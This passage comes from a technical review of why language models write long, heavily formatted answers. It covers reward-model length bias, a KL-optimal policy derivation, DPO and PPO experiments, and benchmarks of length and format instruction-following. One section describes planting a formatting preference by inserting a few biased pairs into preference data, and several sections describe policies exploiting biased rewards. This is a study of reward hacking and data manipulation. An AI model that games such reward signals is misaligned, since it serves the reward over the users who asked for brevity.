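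This design makes it easy to detect a reward model that ignores the prompt. Each answer is right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that always ranked the four answers in the same order would be right in exactly 50% of pairs and put the right answer first 25% of the time. The table compares this baseline with the best dedicated reward model and several general language models used as judges. In the "ranks all four" method, the judge sees the four answers together and ranks them. In the "scores each" method, it gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10. The "yes or no" method uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether an answer is good. The last column shows how often all three wordings of a prompt led to the same ranking.

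| Model and method | Right answer in a pair | Right answer first of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, yes or no | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
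| Qwen3-235B, scores each | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best reward model scores well above the baseline, so its scores do depend on the prompt, but it still ranks the wrong answer first about half the time. Training a policy on such a reward would encourage it somewhat to adapt its style to the situation, but would also give it many mistaken signals.

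It is harder to say how much of this applies to length, because the scores cover all five traits together, and two profiles can be 8 levels apart while having the same level of conciseness. The terse answers also aren't very terse, averaging 528 tokens, compared with 563 for the concise ones and 1,117 for the verbose ones. A reward model could therefore do well here without ever having to prefer a two-sentence answer to a five-paragraph one.

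### Do stronger models follow requests better?

Newer reward models do somewhat better on RMGAP. The first Skywork model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the one tested in RM-Bench, is right in 64.7% of pairs, and its successor on the same base in 68.0%. The improvement might come from better preference data, but the two versions differ in too many ways to attribute it to one change.

Using a much larger language model as the judge helps only a little. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B beats the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge by only 3 points and does no better than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The scoring method matters more. Qwen3-235B is right in 69.8% of pairs when it ranks the answers together and in 58.1% when it scores them one at a time. Part of that difference probably comes from ties, which are common with whole-number scores and count as errors in the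 benchmark. Ties may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B was right in only 30% of pairs, far below chance, when it scored answers one at a time.

The large judges were also much less consistent when they ranked all four answers together. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders, which makes the result sensitive to small changes in wording. But they also shuffled the answers, so some of the inconsistency may come from the order in which the judge saw them rather than the wording of the prompt. High consistency isn't necessarily good either, since a model that ignored the prompt would score 100%.

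The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model, the log ratio described earlier, did poorly. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, it was right in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 62.7% for Tülu 3's separate reward model. The DPO-trained chatbot may still adapt its answers, because the implicit reward measures how training changed an answer's probability, not the probability itself. If the starting model already gave suitable answers a higher probability, the chatbot can keep doing so even if DPO added nothing.

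In EVALUESTEER, asking GPT-4.1-Mini to reason before it chose raised its accuracy as a judge by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values, and by less when it included only style. It made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.1-8B. The gains for style may have been smaller because recognising that an answer is short takes less reasoning than working out which of 200 beliefs bears on a question.

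### Profiles and direct instructions

A written profile is an imperfect substitute for a direct instruction, because a reward model might handle a direct request for brevity better than the same preference in a profile. Users sometimes write "briefly" in their prompts, and a reward model can learn from labellers' reactions to the answers. But it is unlikely to have seen many prompts that start with a list of the user's beliefs.

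However, the judges in EVALUESTEER had an advantage over a reward model in ordinary training. Their instructions told them to choose the better answer for a specific user, which drew attention to the user's profile. A request for two sentences on how to sleep better doesn't specify that length should outweigh completeness. The request is also only one of many influences on the score, and a longer answer can score higher because it has room for more advice.

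The wording of the request probably also matters. Cai and colleagues tested exact limits, where the two answers might fall only a few words either side of the limit, while the concise answers in EVALUESTEER were less than a quarter as long as the verbose ones. The same reward model could therefore score near chance on the first test and respond clearly to the user's preference on the second. It might score short answers higher when a user asks for brevity, but not reliably score a 50-word answer above a 70-word one when the limit is 50 words.

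Some evidence also suggests that a reward model can have a mild length bias and still take account of the prompt. The second-generation Skywork models did best among the dedicated reward models in RMGAP, yet in tests by Fein and colleagues, three models from that generation slightly favoured longer answers to everyday instructions. For those models, a preference for length on ordinary prompts is a poor predictor of how they would score answers to a request for two sentences.

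## How a preference in the reward passes into the trained model

Training can turn a slight preference in the reward into a large change in what a chatbot writes. The size of the change depends on the score gap between long and short answers, the penalty β for moving away from the starting model, and how often the starting model already wrote long answers. A short calculation combines these three factors and also shows when the chatbot should still write long answers despite a request for brevity.

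### From a gap in scores to a share of answers

Reinforcement learning with the penalty described earlier maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For any prompt x, the policy that does this best gives each answer y the probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, write the KL penalty as an average of logarithms and combine it with the reward. For any policy π, the quantity to maximise then becomes

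β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

Dividing the probability of a long answer by that of a short one makes Z(x) cancel, which leaves

odds of a long answer after training = odds before training × exp(Δ / β)

where Δ is, as before, the long answer's score minus the short answer's score for the same prompt.

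The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a user asks for brevity, and the starting model favours short answers 9 to 1. The reward model gives long answers 0.3 points more whatever the prompt says, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(3), or about 20, which raises the share of long answers from 10% to about 69%. If the prompt doesn't mention length and the starting odds are even, the share rises from 50% to about 95%.

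Now suppose the reward model scores the short answer 0.3 points higher when the user asks for brevity. Training then divides the odds of a long answer by 20, and only about 0.6% of answers to that prompt are long. Answers stay long by default, because the reward model still scores long answers higher when the user doesn't mention length. Two chatbots can therefore give equally long answers by default, while only one gives a short answer when a user asks for two sentences.

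The table repeats the calculation for a larger and a smaller β.

| Share of long answers after training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, reward favours long by 0.3 | 65% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Brevity requested, reward still favours long by 0.3 | 17% | 69% | 98% |
| Brevity requested, reward favours short by 0.3 | 6% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.3 points means labellers pick the long answer about 57% of the time. If the policy starts out equally likely to write long and short answers, training with a β of 1 would also make it write long answers about 57% of the time. Any smaller β exaggerates the labellers' preference, and developers often use a β of 0.1 or less.

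In the second row, the request for brevity still divides the odds of a long answer by nine, as it did before training, because the reward adds the same bonus with and without the request. But at a β of 0.1, the user who asks for brevity gets a long answer more than two times out of three.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that, in this formula, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. Most of the measurements in the last two sections count which answer scores higher, so they show which way the reward pushes the policy but not how strongly.

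The calculation assumes only two types of answer, each with a single score. Real answers vary continuously in length, and longer ones usually differ in content too. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the best policy for every prompt, but real training runs usually stop well short of that. They adjust one set of weights for all prompts, so what the policy learns on one prompt can affect its answers to another. If few training prompts ask for brevity, a habit of answering at length learned on the rest could carry over to those that do, even if the reward model would have scored a short answer higher there.

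### How much of the reward came from length

In the earliest detailed experiments on this, length accounted for much of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for chatbots). They used three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and artificially generated preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD).

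Answers became longer in all three. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. A 210-token answer, for example, is compared only with others of similar length, so any gain within a bin must come from something other than length.

| Preference data | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Same, with a stronger KL penalty |
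|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% for WebGPT rests on few comparisons, because training lengthened the answers so much that few of the new ones fell into the same length bins as the old ones. The run with a stronger penalty kept the lengths closer together, so its 15% is probably the better estimate. Even by that estimate, most of the gain came from length. The higher figures for Stack may partly reflect a cap on length, since the starting model's answers were already close to the cap and had little room to grow.

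Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The reward rose as an answer approached a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and fell beyond it. They then used a panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI's models, to compare each trained policy with its starting model.

Policies rewarded by a rule that counts tokens won about as often as policies trained with real reward models, which had learned from thousands of comparisons. The length-only policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The reward-model policies won 58%, 58% and 63%.

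Even if the simulated judges favoured longer answers, that can't fully explain the length-only policy's wins. When the researchers took eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model for each prompt and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The length-only policy won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, and so pushed the policy towards fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, the length-only policy wrote even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons.

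Tripling the penalty coefficient gives a rough test of the odds formula. In the invented example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 would cut the factor of 20 to 2.7 and the share of long answers from 69% to 23%. On WebGPT, tripling the coefficient cut the average length from 230 tokens to 120, close to the starting average of 100. But it made little difference on Stack (257 to 250) or RLCD (94 to 97). The cap on length may explain the Stack result. The RLCD result doesn't fit the formula, perhaps because the runs stopped before reaching their best policies.

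### Length under direct preference optimization

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's public dialogue data and on human judgements of Reddit post summaries. The preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summary data. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

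The odds formula also applies to DPO, because DPO trains toward the same best policy for the reward implied by the data. Park and colleagues trained models with β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the models with smaller values wrote longer answers on average, as the formula predicts.

A 5% difference in the data can double the length of the output, possibly because the implied reward keeps rising with length. If it rises steadily, an answer 200 tokens longer than another gets 50 times the bonus of one that is 4 tokens longer, and the formula then exponentiates the bonus. Standard DPO also learns only from the answers in its dataset. Once the policy writes answers longer than nearly all of those, no comparison in the data penalises the extra length.

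Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between answer length and KL divergence from the starting model, so a longer answer isn't simply a sign that training has moved the policy a long way. Some policies trained with a length penalty had moved further from the starting model than ordinary DPO policies that wrote answers of the same average length.

The labellers' preferences may not fully explain length growth under DPO, either. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues, with a proof, that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to the length of the answers it compares. If so, some of the doubling could come from the algorithm, and a DPO-trained chatbot's long answers would be weaker evidence of what labellers liked.

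### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

In these experiments, the researchers had to infer what the preference data rewarded. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead added a known preference to the data and traced it through the reward model to the policy.

The researchers took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 labelled, and deleted every example containing bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers were identical except that the preferred one used bold text or a list. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on 200 pairs per format, built in the same way.

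| Training data for the reward model | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered data only | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| Plus 0.14% planted pairs for that format | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Plus 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| Plus 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.7% is at most about 500. So few pairs can have a large effect because their two answers differ only in formatting, and no pairs in the filtered data favor the unformatted answer. Ordinary preference data can have the same effect, although they are messier. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs without removing formatted answers or adding pairs that favor them, it scored the bold version higher in 89.0% of test pairs and the list version higher in 92.5%.

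They next used a reward model trained with 0.7% planted bold pairs and 1.4% planted list pairs to choose among answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. With best-of-256 sampling, the share of answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share containing a list rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest, given that the reward model favoured each format in at least 80% of matched pairs. But the 256 candidates differ in much more than format, so bold text is only one of many things that affect their scores. Best-of-n sampling also can't select an answer with a list if none of the candidates has one.

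Training changed the policy much more. The starting model was a version of the same Llama model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and it almost never used bold text. The researchers compared offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers, the reward model picks the best and worst for each prompt, and the policy trains on those pairs. Iterative DPO does this in three rounds, each with fresh answers from the latest policy. The last two rows of the table show other teams' models, which had the same starting model but no planted preference.

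| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO, planted preference | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO, planted preference | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO, planted preference | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| OpenRLHF PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods that keep sampling from the current policy exploit a biased reward more efficiently than offline methods. One round of iterative DPO on a third of the prompts changed the formatting about as much as offline DPO on all of them, so iterative DPO's larger overall effect came from the later rounds.

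The odds formula suggests another reason. After each round, the latest policy became the new reference for the KL penalty. Each round can then multiply the odds by exp(Δ/β) again, so three rounds can have the same effect as dividing β by three. In the data, offline DPO raised the odds of bold text about 12-fold and iterative DPO about 100-fold. Full compounding would have given 12 × 12 × 12, or about 1,700-fold, so the preference built up over the rounds, but far less than the formula allows. PPO also started with a weaker penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01 compared with 0.1 for DPO. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling from the current policy.

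Both of the other teams' models used far more formatting than the starting model, and one used more bold text than any of the policies with a planted preference. So a policy can learn to use bold text and lists even when the reward model's training data wasn't deliberately biased.

### The same effect in a larger model

Most of these policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger change in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot that had already been through preference training. The researchers, at NVIDIA, collected over 40,000 human comparisons. They trained one reward model on the English-language part (general, scientific and coding tasks) and another on the multilingual part. They then trained separate copies of the chatbot with each of these reward models and, as a baseline, with an older NVIDIA reward model.

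The table gives averages per answer on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user prompts.

| Policy | Characters | Headings | Bold markers | List items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 3,790 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| English reward model | 13,133 | 9.7 | 25.3 | 29.0 |
| Multilingual reward model | 3,607 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 9.6 |
| Older reward model | 4,154 | 1.7 | 14.1 | 18.3 |

After training with the English reward model, the average answer was about three and a half times as long as before, at roughly 2,000 words. In the comparisons used to build that reward model, the preferred answers were only 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones. The number of headings rose 16-fold. List items increased less than length did, so the new answers have fewer per page.

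One of the paper's examples is a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The original chatbot gave a tune and a short explanation. The retrained one added a guide to the notation, software recommendations and tips for composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that beginners may welcome such extras and that other readers can skip them, though they admit that not all of them will be useful.

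They attribute the growth to the English reward model's preference for length. RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models favor style over correctness, provides independent evidence of that preference. When both answers were concise, the English reward model picked the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was long and the correct one concise. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, and the policy trained with it wrote answers about as long as before.

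The training runs differed in other ways, however. The policy trained with the English reward model ran for 430 steps, against 90 for the multilingual one and 100 for the baseline. It also had a lower learning rate, because an earlier attempt at the higher rate collapsed, and each run used its own set of prompts. The longer training may explain some of the difference between the English and multilingual results. Even so, the study measured a preference for length in a reward model and then a large increase in length in the policy trained with it. This is good evidence that such a preference can pass from the reward model into the policy, in a large and fairly recent model.

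### Prompts that ask for a short answer

These experiments support the claim that preference training can change a chatbot's defaults. They provide much weaker evidence about whether those defaults persist when users ask for brevity, because they mostly measure answers to prompts that don't ask for it. Some of the real user prompts in WildBench probably do, but an average over the whole set can't show the results for those prompts alone.

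The Reddit summaries come closest to a request for brevity, because a summary is meant to be short. DPO still made the models' summaries about twice as long as those in the data. But the task sets no explicit limit, and a summary of double the usual length can still be short. The people who judged the summaries also slightly preferred longer ones, so training may have amplified their preference for this task rather than made the model worse at following an instruction.

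How often a model gives long answers by default doesn't by itself show how often it will do so when the user asks for brevity. In the invented example, a model that gives long answers 95% of the time by default could still give them 69% of the time after such a request, or only 0.6%. Which figure is closer depends on whether the reward accounts for the request, and reward models differ in this.

If a policy still writes long answers when asked for brevity, scoring its answers with the reward model used in training would help find the cause. If long answers score higher than short ones even on prompts that ask for brevity, the reward is the cause. If short answers score higher, the policy is losing reward by writing at length. The habit may then have carried over from other prompts, or it may have been in the starting model and training didn't go far enough to remove it.

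## Tests of models given explicit length and formatting instructions

### Word limits on everyday requests

The simplest way to test whether long answers persist is to compare a model's answers to the same ordinary prompts with and without a word limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, reports such a comparison. Its models are too old to represent today's chatbots, but the researchers also gave some of them extra preference training, which makes the study useful for studying why long answers persist.

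AlpacaEval-LI (for "length-instructed") tests whether chatbots keep to a word limit. It uses 802 of the 805 general requests in AlpacaEval 2, a set for comparing chatbots, and leaves out the three that already specified a length. Each request begins with an added instruction to answer in a certain number of words or fewer. The limit is the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 version), Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large gave to the original prompt. The limits are realistic because a strong model had already answered each prompt within that length without being asked to.

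The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit in 49.3% of its answers, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, broke it in 7.0%.

The paper also reports how often answers exceed a limit that the prompt doesn't mention. It doesn't state that these are the same limits it gives in other prompts. If they are, only the reference model with the shortest answer to each prompt meets the limit, except in a tie, so the three reference models' rates of meeting it should add up to 100% or slightly more. The rates are 8.9%, 42.2% and 50.3%, a total of 101.4%, so the limits are almost certainly the same.

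| Model | Over the limit when the prompt omits it | Over the limit when the prompt states it | Average words, omitted → stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% | 277 → 187 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% | 282 → 180 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 219 → 183 |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 223 → 158 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.2% | 10.2% | 302 → 154 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% | 303 → 145 |

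GPT-4 Turbo's answers became about a third shorter on average, so its 49.3% rate does not show that it ignored the limit half the time. The two Llama 3 models had the longest default answers in the table and cut them by about half, so a long default is a poor guide to how a model responds to a limit. Claude and Mistral started with lower rates partly because their own answers were among those used to set the limits.

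Llama 3's good results also depend on fairly generous limits. When the researchers reduced the limits in steps to a tenth of their original size, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with further DPO training broke them more often. On a second benchmark of 240 prompts, built similarly from the harder questions in MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct broke 20.0% of the limits and GPT-4 Turbo broke 44.2%.

### Adding preference training

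If preference training alone made models ignore limits, more of it should raise the violation rate. The researchers trained several Llama models on 3,200 prompts from OpenAssistant, the public dataset that Cai and colleagues used for their reward models. The preferred answer was at least 10 words longer in 1,894 answer pairs and at least 10 words shorter in 1,083. They used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then DPO on the pairs. For Meta's own chat models, which had already had preference training, the paper describes the added step only as DPO.

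| Model | Over the limit when the prompt omits it | Over the limit when the prompt states it | Average words, omitted → stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, pretrained only | not reported | 62.6% | 582 when stated |
| The same, after supervised tuning and DPO | 60.7% | 65.8% | 211 → 216 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 84.8% | 28.2% | 296 → 162 |
| The same, after further DPO | 66.8% | 15.1% | 218 → 135 |
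| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% | 303 → 145 |
| The same, after further DPO | 86.5% | 7.1% | 308 → 143 |

The rise from 62.6% to 65.8% in the first two rows is only weak evidence for the popular explanation. The pretrained model mostly wasn't answering the questions. It wrote 582 words on average and won 0.6% of its quality comparisons, so its violation rate is a poor measure of obedience. Results for the smaller pretrained Llama-3-8B also differ by benchmark. After the same training, its violation rate fell from 71.6% to 58.1% on AlpacaEval-LI but rose from 27.9% to 50.8% on the MT-Bench version. The study has no results for a model with supervised tuning alone, so it can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the supervised tuning before it.

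The model in the second row averaged 211 words without the limit and 216 with it, so the instruction didn't shorten its answers. For the Llama-3-8B model with the same training, stating the limit raised the average from 188 words to 202. Perhaps the number acted as a cue for how much to write.

The likely reason, as with Cai and colleagues' reward models, is that few OpenAssistant prompts set a word limit. DPO can also teach a model to obey word limits, since adding them to these same pairs lowered the Llama-2-70B model's violation rate to 7.1%.

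The researchers also tested the length-penalised form of DPO that Park and colleagues had proposed. With the stronger of two penalties, the Llama-2-70B model broke 45.0% of the length limits, compared with 65.8% under ordinary DPO. The penalty had made the model's responses shorter by default, but stating a limit still made little difference. When the prompts didn't state the limits, the model exceeded them 48.6% of the time.

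The chat models provide the cleanest comparison because the study reports their results before and after further DPO, with and without the length limit. After further DPO, Llama-2-70B-Chat's violation rate fell from 28.2% to 15.1%, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hardly changed. Preference training therefore doesn't always make models worse at following length limits.

DPO also shortened Llama-2-70B-Chat's answers when the prompt gave no length limit, so the model may have broken fewer limits without following the instruction any better. Comparing the odds of an overlong answer with and without a stated limit helps separate the two effects. Before DPO, 84.8% of answers were over the limit when the prompt omitted it, or odds of 5.6 to 1. Stating the limit cut the odds to 0.39 to 1, dividing them by about 14. After DPO, stating the limit divided the odds by about 11. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it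 divided them by about 100 before the extra training and 84 after. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. By this measure, the instruction worked about as well as before, and Llama-2-70B-Chat broke fewer limits mainly because it wrote less by default.

These results also show how much the details of training matter. Meta's chat model broke 28.2% of the limits and the researchers' own version broke 65.8%, although both started from the pretrained Llama-2-70B and went through preference training.

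### Exact counts and upper limits

A model can also break a word limit because it can't keep track of how much it has written. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested this on 26 models with 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task came with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and instructions to write exactly, at most or at least that many.

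The benchmark measures how far an answer is from the requested length, then turns the result into a score. For exact lengths, the formulas are

deviation = (actual length − requested length) / requested length

score = 100 × e^(−2 × deviation) if the answer is too long

score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the answer is too short

An answer that is 20% too long scores 67, and one that is 20% too short scores 37. The researchers penalized long answers less because a user can delete the excess.

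GPT-4o averaged 49.1 on exact lengths and 97.0 on upper limits. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, did best on exact lengths with 75.4 and scored 99.5 on upper limits. The upper-limit scores are hard to compare with GPT-4o's 39.0% violation rate on AlpacaEval-LI, which seems much worse. An average near 100 can include many small overruns that would each count as a violation. Half of the upper limits are also 512 words or more, which many answers would meet anyway. If GPT-4o met all of those, it averaged 94 on the five shorter limits. With the same penalty as for exact lengths, a score of 94 is equivalent to every answer running about 3% over. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 82.3 on upper limits, gives an overrun of about 22%.

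To find out whether models can track the length of their answers, the researchers asked each one to include a word count. In the examples they present, models wrote too much when asked for a short answer and reported fewer words than they had written, while they wrote too little when asked for a long answer and reported more. This suggests that poor counting causes some violations, although models may only be repeating the number in the prompt. GLM-4-9B-Chat, for instance, reported counts that matched the instruction even when its answers didn't.

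The pattern makes it hard to infer the cause of the errors from their direction. A model with a strong habit of writing 300 words would overshoot a target of 50 words and undershoot a target of 4,000, but so would a model that counts badly and falls back on a typical length. To separate these explanations, researchers need a request that doesn't depend on counting.

Inability to count is becoming a less likely explanation when the strongest models miss a requested length. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tested seven models on 600 prompts with requirements that code can check. With reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, met 96.7% of its exact word counts and 98.3% of its exact sentence counts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 met 87.2% and 95.7%. Weaker models still struggled, and DeepSeek-R1 met only 37.0% of the word counts.

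These rates appear to exclude cases where a model got the surrounding structure wrong, since GPT-5.5 met only 65.3% of all the benchmark's requirements. They may also apply to a short field within the answer rather than the whole answer. Even so, if a model can write an exact number of sentences on request, inability to count is a poor explanation for why it writes five paragraphs when a user asks for two sentences about sleep.

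IFHierBench also tests formatting instructions, which even the best models often failed to follow. A prompt might ask for a Markdown report with three sections, where one section must have two subsections and one of those must be a single sentence containing a particular word. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 86.7% of prompts with no nesting, 49.3% with one level and 35.3% with three. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, because one mistake fails the whole prompt and a badly formed section fails everything inside it. Mao and Chen suggest that the prompts used in instruction training rarely have nested requirements.

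The benchmark's structural instructions ask for lists, headings, labelled sections or JSON (a standard data format), so a model's tendency to add structure doesn't conflict with them. Testing whether a model keeps adding unwanted bullet points or other formatting requires the opposite kind of request, such as one for plain paragraphs or an answer without em dashes.

### Asking for a brief answer

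Users often ask for a short answer without giving a number. A model doesn't need to count words to follow a request such as "be brief", so a long reply to it is better evidence of a habit of writing at length than a missed word limit is. But the request sets no length to test against, so researchers can measure how much shorter the answers become, then ask people whether they are short enough.

The prompts in Hakim (2026), *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, come closer to this kind of request, though they still set limits. The study ran 31 models on 1,485 standard test problems and identified 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven models then answered those 115 problems under three conditions, including a control that used the original prompts. In the "brief" condition, prompts asked for "a BRIEF solution in under 50 words" for mathematics,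 at most 10 words for reading questions, and a letter and one sentence for multiple-choice questions. The "direct" condition asked for the final answer alone.

The large models' median answer fell 60%, from 197 tokens in the control condition to 78 in the brief one. The small models' answers became only 15% shorter. Hakim attributes the difference to larger models' greater sensitivity to instructions, though they had also written more to begin with and so had more to cut.

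By the usual measure of persistence, then, most of the large models' default length disappeared, but many of the answers probably still broke the limits. At the paper's conversion rate of 1.3 tokens per word, 78 tokens is about 60 words. That is over the limit for both the mathematics and the reading questions, and would make a very long sentence for the multiple-choice ones. If 78 is the median over individual answers, at least half were at least that long.

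In the direct condition, the prompt asked only for a number, a letter, or "Yes" or "No", but the median answer was still 57 tokens long. One of the four large models appears to be a pretrained model without chat training, so it might have kept writing after it had answered. But that model produced only a quarter of the answers, so even if all of its answers were that long, at least a third of the other three models' answers must have been 57 tokens or longer.

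The control condition also included some requests for brevity. Its reading prompts included an instruction to answer with only "Yes" or "No", yet the answers averaged more than 100 tokens. For 34 of the 115 problems, the experiment therefore compared one request for a short answer with another.

The large models' accuracy also rose from 40.2% to 66.5% in the brief condition, so the extra words weren't always useful. However, Hakim chose the problems because large models did badly on them, so the gain may not carry over to other questions. The paper also gives two slightly different lists of the seven models, which makes the exact figures less certain.

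Hakim suggests that preference training may explain the verbosity, because labellers reward thoroughness and larger models have more capacity to learn that preference. The experiment can't test this, since it changes the prompt and not the training, but it does show that changing the prompt can reduce the verbosity, at least in large models.

None of the length tests so far used "be brief" alone, so the results for numerical limits are only a rough guide to how models respond to that request. A model that counts badly might do better with a plain request than with a limit of 80 words. It might also do worse, because "brief" is open to interpretation, and a model that writes 300 words by default could write 200 and arguably comply.

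### When two instructions conflict

Some experiments look for built-in tendencies by giving a model two instructions it can't follow at once. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory instructions. One pair required both at least 10 sentences and fewer than 5, and another required both at least 300 words and fewer than 50. The other pairs concerned language, capital letters and the use of particular words. The researchers tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

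To measure a model's leaning, they put both instructions in the user's message, ran the test in both orders, and calculated

constraint bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

Here R₁ is the share of answers that follow only the first instruction, and R₂ is the share that follow only the second. Suppose 60% of answers have at least 10 sentences, 20% have fewer than 5, and the rest fall in between. The bias is then (60 − 20) / (60 + 20), or 0.5 in favour of the longer answer. A bias of 0 means the model follows each instruction equally often, and a bias of 1 or −1 means it always follows the same instruction whenever it follows either.

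All six models leaned towards 10 or more sentences, but they differed on word count. Llama-3.1-8B strongly favoured 300 words or more, while Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured fewer than 50. A general preference for length does not easily explain Qwen's results, because it leaned towards the longer option for sentences but the shorter one for words. Many of the tasks were blog posts, stories and similar pieces, which normally have more than 10 sentences, so the shared leaning may partly reflect the type of writing.

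Geng and colleagues suggest that leanings shared by all the models come from pretraining data or model design, and that differences between models come from how each was built and trained. They didn't test either explanation, but their results give no particular reason to blame preference training.

A model's preference between two conflicting instructions is also different from a default that persists despite a single instruction. Even a weak tendency toward long answers can decide the length when a prompt asks for both a long answer and a short one, but that tendency has to override the instruction when the prompt asks only for a short answer.

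The same model can look strongly biased toward long answers when a prompt asks for both length and brevity, but fairly obedient when it asks only for brevity. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's default makes a long answer 2.7 times as likely as a short one. A request for length multiplies those odds by 20, and a request for brevity divides them by 20. If the prompt contains both requests, they cancel out and the odds stay at 2.7 to 1. About 73% of answers are then long, and the constraint bias is 0.46. If the prompt asks only for brevity, the odds fall to 0.135 to 1, and about 12% of answers are long.

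In the study's baseline test, the researchers gave the models one instruction at a time, and the models followed it in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. These figures are averages across all six kinds of instruction, so they don't show how often the models stayed under 50 words when told to.

The conflict test, which puts one instruction in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, is more useful for understanding system prompts. On average across several versions, the models followed only the system prompt's instruction in 10% to 46% of cases, even though developers generally intend it to take priority. A hidden instruction to be thorough could still explain some long answers, but in these models it would often have failed to override a user's request for brevity.

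### Requests that fade during a conversation

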